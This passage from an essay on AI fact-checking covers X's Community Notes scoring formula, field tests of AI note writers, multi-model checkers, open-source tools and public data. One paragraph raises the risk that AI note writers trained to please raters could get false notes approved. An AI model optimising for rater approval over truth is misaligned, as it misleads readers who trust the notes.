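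Thwaites and Watkins consider an objection drawn from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. If a checker caught every falsehood, people would believe whatever it left unflagged and forget how to defend their beliefs. They reply that developers should flag only high-stakes claims, so that users can't treat a missing flag as approval, and should show the evidence for each flag. Both replies now look weaker, because in the labelling experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people became more inclined to believe false claims whose pictures had no AI label, and in He and colleagues' experiments, participants followed wrong verdicts even though they could see the sources.

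They also consider whether checkers will reproduce their developers' prejudices, for example in deciding which claims are high-stakes. They recommend open datasets and more research on bias, and accept that openness alone won't solve the problem. But the second harm they attribute to misinformation is that it lets people with authority exploit those who trust them, and a widely trusted checker gives its owner the same opportunity.

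In *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, Williams (2026) argues against giving AI a privileged position. Most people can't judge experts' data, so they depend on intermediaries such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups to tell them which findings to trust. These intermediaries know what their audiences worry about, and they attack each other's mistakes. Williams fears that an AI system with the power to delete or bury claims would end arguments that might have exposed its errors.

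Part of the argument is that developers need a reliable method to know which claims are misinformation, but they can't know that a method is reliable unless they already know which claims are misinformation. Williams accepts that some cases are obvious, but points out that getting those right doesn't show that a system can handle disputed ones.

Events eventually settle many claims, which makes the circularity less serious. Developers can test a checker on last year's predictions, or on accusations that a court has since resolved. The circularity also affects newspapers and professional fact-checkers, who can't check their work independently of their own methods either. But human intermediaries have rivals with different methods, and the five-newspaper calculation measures this advantage.

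Williams is less convincing in supposing that people are needed to make information trustworthy to the public. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues changed minds on both sides of American politics, and the right-leaning one often did so with fact-checks from organisations that many conservatives distrust. The argument also applies much more strongly to systems that remove posts than to a chatbot that answers a question and leaves the post up.

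*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises what Williams calls the symmetry problem for its own side. Dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust, as Russia's fact-checking network has done. Williams doubts that a neutral test can usually tell them apart, and would rather let them dispute each other's claims than appoint a referee who might be wrong. That is reasonable where the honest side has enough staff to respond. But in a news desert, there may be no rival to contradict a false claim about the council or an AI system's false verdict on it. The father Thwaites and Watkins describe has the most to gain from an automated checker in a place like that, where he would also be least likely to find out when it was wrong.

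## Ways to use AI for verification without a single arbiter

A town without a newspaper could rely on an AI checker more safely if people outside the company that runs it could catch its mistakes and overrule it. Platforms, researchers and fact-checkers have tried several designs that might allow this. These designs are useful only if they check claims reasonably well. Someone also still makes the final decision in each of them.

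### AI writes the notes and people judge them

The largest trial is on X. Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI systems that write Community Notes. Volunteers rate these notes alongside human ones, and X displays only those that people with different viewpoints accept.

A simple vote would favour whichever political side had more raters. X instead fits a statistical model to all the ratings, counting "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the current formula:

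predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the overall mean.
- i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate generously.
- i_n is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions.

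The algorithm infers the viewpoint factors from the pattern of people's ratings, without asking about their politics. X displays a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. (A second model, added in late 2025, can also approve notes that have fewer ratings.)

Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and 100 people rate each of two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint factor of −1 and twenty have +1. They rate each note either "helpful" or "not helpful":

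| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | 80 | 60 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 80% | 75% |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Viewpoint factor | −0.50 | 0 |

For Note A, the formula has to give 1 for the larger group and 0 for the smaller one, so 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0. The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5. Note A would win a simple vote, but it fails both of X's tests. Note B passes because its support doesn't depend on viewpoint.

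The real calculation also includes a penalty that pulls note terms towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. If k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average rating after subtracting the other parts of the formula, then

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 9)

With 100 ratings, Note B's term would drop to about 0.5, which is still enough for display. With only 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would be at most 0.38, and X would wait for more ratings. The penalty stops a handful of friends from getting a note displayed, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had passed the main model's other checks and found that a third of them would have reached 0.40 without the penalty.

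### Li and Bakker's field test

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. One model, Grok-4-fast, searched the web and X for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. GPT-5-mini declined to write notes for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and for 6.9% because there was too little evidence. Software then checked each note's links, length and wording.

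The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters in the middle of the viewpoint scale, which corresponds closely to political left and right, rated the AI notes about 10 percentage points more favourably than the human notes.

Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, and their estimates implied that the advantage was about 9.5 points among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. X's formula requires support from both sides, so the smaller figure matters more than the average suggests. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating in 71.0% of comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8%, and preferred the human note in 13.2%.

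Despite the better ratings, X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Judged not helpful by X's algorithm | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average note term | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Li and Bakker link the lower display rate of AI notes to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes attract fewer ratings, so the penalty affects them more. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note needs an r̄ of 0.56 to reach the threshold if it has 22 ratings, but 0.47 if it has 51.

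To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The average note term was then 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, a statistically significant difference. But 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have qualified for display, a gap too small to show that AI notes would qualify more often if they arrived on time.

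R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* studied all 24 AI accounts that wrote notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human-written notes. This comparison overstates the AI writers' advantage, because people also wrote notes on many posts that the AI writers never attempted, and many of those posts probably attracted few raters.

Li and Bakker also found that raters with reservations called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% vs. 22.6%). They were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased, but more likely to say no note was needed (36.6% vs. 25.7%), often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Nobody independently checked whether the notes were true, so the test measured only raters' approval.

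### Is approval across party lines enough?

Two political sides can agree on something false, or one can reject a true statement it dislikes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. The note earned "helpful" status within about three hours. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked its 160,000-plus Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and the note lost that status about a day later. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign worked. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals from this channel and another.

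AI writers might also get more false notes approved, because developers can train them to please raters. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X's own system uses a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful, and a second model rejects drafts that raters probably won't like. Raters who don't open the link could rate a false note helpful if it sounds neutral and cites a respected source.

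Some evidence suggests that approved notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. That study predates the AI writers and covers a subject on which good sources are easy to find. Readers can also reject a note, because the post stays in place and the note usually links to its evidence.

The more persuasive reply is that requiring raters' approval can limit the power of an AI system's owner even if it doesn't establish truth. An owner who slanted the system towards one party would have trouble getting slanted notes past raters from the other. This protection depends on raters noticing the slant, and it doesn't cover bias in which posts the system ignores, because raters can vote only on the notes it writes.

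Raters also have limited time to correct a mistake, because X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it. If the county treasurer found his bank statement in the third week, new ratings couldn't remove a displayed note saying that the county had paid twice.

### X still owns the system

X wrote the scoring formula, chose the threshold and decides which AI writers can take part. A new AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 notes. One check uses a model to predict how raters will react. X then sets the writer's daily quota using the share of its recent notes that earned "helpful" status minus the share judged not helpful. A writer that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500.

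X's own AI writer wrote 41% of all notes proposed under these rules in June 2026 and 52% of those that X displayed. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of displayed notes each day. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to Indicator. Some of those contributors were probably X's, since its writer uses several accounts.

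X also has advantages that outsiders lack. It forbids developers to train or fine-tune a foundation model on its content, so a competitor can't easily build its own version of the specially trained Grok. Another of X's models withdraws the company's notes when it predicts they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it means X's software ends the vote early.

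X addresses some of these concerns. Its AI writer uses the same public interface and faces the same raters as other AI writers, and anyone can read its code and prompts. Independent developers do take part. An early one, nathanpmyoung, reports in *World's First AI Community Note* that his notes received more than 700,000 views in three weeks. Human writers also remain important, since 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI-proposed note.

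X publishes the ratings and scoring code for Community Notes, so outsiders can test its decisions. Laprevotte designed an additional rule that would display a note if its support from both sides was at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X had already accepted. The rule also includes safeguards against weak support and late opposition. He replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes and found that the rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X displayed. When X showed notes to randomly chosen users, 85.8% of their ratings of the notes the rule would have added were favourable, compared with 86.5% for notes that X had displayed but the rule would not have.

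The same work shows how hard it is to protect such a system from manipulation. In Laprevotte's simulations, adding the rule reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it raised the share that five accounts working together could get displayed from 4.0% to 17.7%.

Researchers could not run this kind of replay on Meta's version, because Meta keeps its algorithm closed. Even on X, they can publicly contest the company's decisions by showing that a different rule might work better, but only X can adopt it.

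Volunteers do most of the work. R Street Institute found that raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every displayed human note. At R Street's assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, that is about 7.6 hours of volunteer time for an AI note and 22.7 hours for a human one. A professional might check a simple claim in less time. The extra hours produce agreement between people who usually disagree, and cheaper AI writing won't greatly reduce the time needed to reach it.

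### What fact-checkers think of it

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers from organisations that operate in 41 countries and follow the International Fact-Checking Network's code. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". The interviewees liked its potential to cover local and emerging claims that professionals miss, and some watched the notes for leads. But they thought notes arrived too slowly, especially on polarising subjects, and they disliked that the people who wrote and rated them were anonymous.

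Most interviewees saw volunteers as a useful addition. Volunteers could handle simple claims, such as an old photo presented as new, while professionals investigated contested or dangerous ones. The interviewees accepted AI for drafting notes, summarising evidence and finding old fact-checks, but many wanted a person to approve the result. One worried that AI systems built in one part of the world for use everywhere misread local questions.

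The interviews took place between May and September 2025, and X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September, so most interviewees were making predictions. Li and Bakker's results support the predictions about context, since raters often found AI notes unnecessary, but not those about accuracy, since raters saw no clear difference in accuracy between AI and human notes.

Bozkurt and colleagues combine these views into a proposed system. AI would sort the posts that users flag, volunteers would add notes to the easier ones with AI help, and professionals would investigate the rest. Volunteers could also pass difficult claims to the professionals. This seems a sensible use of scarce staff, though nobody has yet tested the whole system. The sorting is its weak point. If the platform's AI classed the paving allegation as minor, a professional might never see it, and the platform would have influenced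 the outcome without issuing a verdict.

### AI tools run by independent fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations could also run the AI themselves and publish the results under their own names. Many already use AI for part of their work. Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees used it to transcribe speech, gather evidence and recognise claims that someone had already checked. The Network's code requires members to be non-partisan, disclose their sources and methods, and have an open corrections policy. An outside assessor checks that they comply.

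This design can do more of an editor's verification work than the others, because a fact-checker who finds a gap in the documents can phone the county treasurer. People can also challenge a verdict in several ways. The treasurer can ask for a correction, another organisation can publish a different verdict, and an assessor can check whether the fact-checker followed the code, but none of them can order every fact-checker to change its verdict.

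Staff time is the main expense. R Street Institute found no separate figure for fact-checking, so it uses a rate of $55.11 an hour for professional editing. It notes that a check can take from hours to weeks. At that rate, an eight-hour check would cost about $440. A $500,000 budget, which is more than most fact-checking organisations have, would pay for about 1,100 such checks a year if it covered nothing else. AI could reduce the hours spent searching, but the interviews don't measure by how much.

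Platforms could regain control through funding. Bozkurt and colleagues say fact-checkers need financial support from platforms, and Meta has already shown how quickly a platform can withdraw it. Fact-checking organisations could also lose some of their independence if they choose the same AI supplier, because they might then publish the same mistakes.

The code gives the Network some power too, because an organisation that loses certification can also lose funding and damage its reputation. This power is less worrying than control over verdicts, since the Network judges how its members work and doesn't tell them what to conclude. Members could reduce both risks by stating which model they used for each check and what a person verified.

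### Several models with separate evidence

Another option is to give a claim to several models, let each search different sources, and show the user where they disagree. For the paving story, one model might search the county's published budget, another the newspaper archive and a third the court records. If two models found two payments and the other found a mention of a refund, the user should see all three results, because a majority vote would hide the refund.

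GauntletScore, which uses models from different companies, is the closest real test of this approach so far. It stores each model's answer with the passage the answer is based on. Hobbs and Hinson found that its balanced accuracy was 1.66 and 2.17 percentage points higher than two of its models achieved alone. But on a sample of 2,992 claims, it beat the third, a general-purpose frontier model, by only 0.37 points, which could be due to chance.

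The test provides little evidence about whether giving each model separate evidence would help, because every model read the same supplied document. Hobbs and Hinson had turned off the system's web search to match the benchmark. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so giving models different sources could help more than adding another company's model.

Disagreements between models can be informative even when they don't improve the final score. GauntletScore's first two models outvoted the third on 175 claims. They were right on 144, and the third was right on the other 31. A user who saw only the final label would have no reason to recheck those claims.

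Showing every disagreement might also make people doubt true claims, as "unverifiable" verdicts did in one of the chatbot experiments by He and colleagues. A display could reduce this problem by stating what the models disagree about. For example, it could say "one source mentions a refund", which is much more informative than "two of three models agree".

Extra models cost money, and GauntletScore consulted its slower, more expensive third model on about four claims in five. But the added cost can be small. Hobbs and Hinson also describe a panel of ten small open models that scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at roughly 1/64 of the price. A county library could probably afford such a panel.

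Whoever decides how to combine the models' answers has a good deal of power over which errors the system makes. Because GauntletScore requires two models to agree that a claim is contradicted, it wrongly rejects fewer supported claims than its third model alone (17.5% rather than 20.3%) but misses more unsupported ones (22.5% rather than 20.5%). An editor checking an accusation of theft might reasonably accept more wrongful rejections in order to miss fewer unsupported claims. The company that sells GauntletScore made this choice for all users, and it keeps the code, the rules and the models' identities secret. Users can inspect the stored evidence and disagree with a verdict, but they can't change how the system weighs the answers.

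### Open-source checkers

Anyone can read, change and rerun the code of an open-source checker. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) provides the code for a system that writes Community Notes, along with a dataset of 78,698 posts about American politics.

The system first lists what a reader would need to know to judge a post. One post in the dataset accused Democrats of voting to make the government publish child sexual abuse material. The post didn't name the bill, so one of the system's search tasks was to find it. The search identified the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly prohibits releasing such material, and found the record of the vote. A model then wrote a short note from the search results. While writing, it could no longer search the web and could cite only links from those results.

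Because these steps are separate, a critic can more easily trace a mistake to a wrong question, a missed document or a misreading of the documents found.

Singh and colleagues tested the system on 488 posts, and it wrote notes for 99% of them. Human judges preferred its notes to human-written notes with "helpful" status in 69% of comparisons, and to notes from a model that made one ordinary web search in 59%. The second result suggests that listing the missing information first helps. These preferences don't prove that the notes were accurate, though the judges were asked to check facts and sources as well as helpfulness.

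The code is free, but running it costs money. Li and Bakker, whose code is also public, say their budget for AI services determined how many notes they could write. Neither team gives a cost per note, though Sánchez's document tests suggest roughly a dollar or less per correct answer.

Both systems also depend on companies that outsiders don't control. Singh and colleagues used commercial models with web search from Google and OpenAI, among others, and Li and Bakker used Grok and GPT-5-mini. If Google changes its search results or OpenAI retires a model, someone who runs the same code may get a different verdict and have no way to tell why.

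To repeat a check exactly, people would need a model they can download and saved copies of the pages it used. Suitable models already exist, including the one Lu and Setiawan tested. Sharing the saved pages is harder, because publishers may object to having their articles republished. A public hash of each page would at least let someone with legal access confirm that they were reading the same version.

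Open code lets anyone dispute a verdict, but it doesn't give them an audience. A resident could rerun a check, find the missed refund and publish a better verdict that nobody reads. If one social network showed only the original version, the network would still control which verdict most people saw.

### Publicly funded infrastructure

Governments already pay for much of the evidence that checkers use. R Street Institute found that Community Notes disputing factual claims cited American statistical agencies more than 3,500 times in seven months, and that AI writers cited them at a higher rate than people did.

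This evidence is expensive to produce. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had a budget of about $700 million in 2024, more than any fact-checking organisation could afford. But the agency publishes its figures for everyone, so the cost doesn't rise when another newspaper or AI checker uses them.

Public funding also gives politicians a way to interfere. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau hours after a weak jobs report, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. Private payroll data and economists' own estimates make it harder for anyone to falsify national unemployment figures unnoticed. A public agency that issued verdicts on political claims would tempt politicians to interfere much more, and ordinary residents would have fewer ways to check its work.

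Governments can fund verification tools without funding anyone to rule on what is true. EU research grants helped fund InVID-WeVerify, a free browser extension that splits a video into still frames and helps users search for earlier copies. A journalist who uses it decides what the results mean, and another journalist can repeat the search and reach a different conclusion.

Public money could do the same for local records. If the state had paid counties to publish every payment and refund in a searchable form, the reporter on the paving story, a resident or any AI checker could have found the refund before the story ran. The county could still have left the refund out, but the paving firm's and its bank's records could have exposed the omission.
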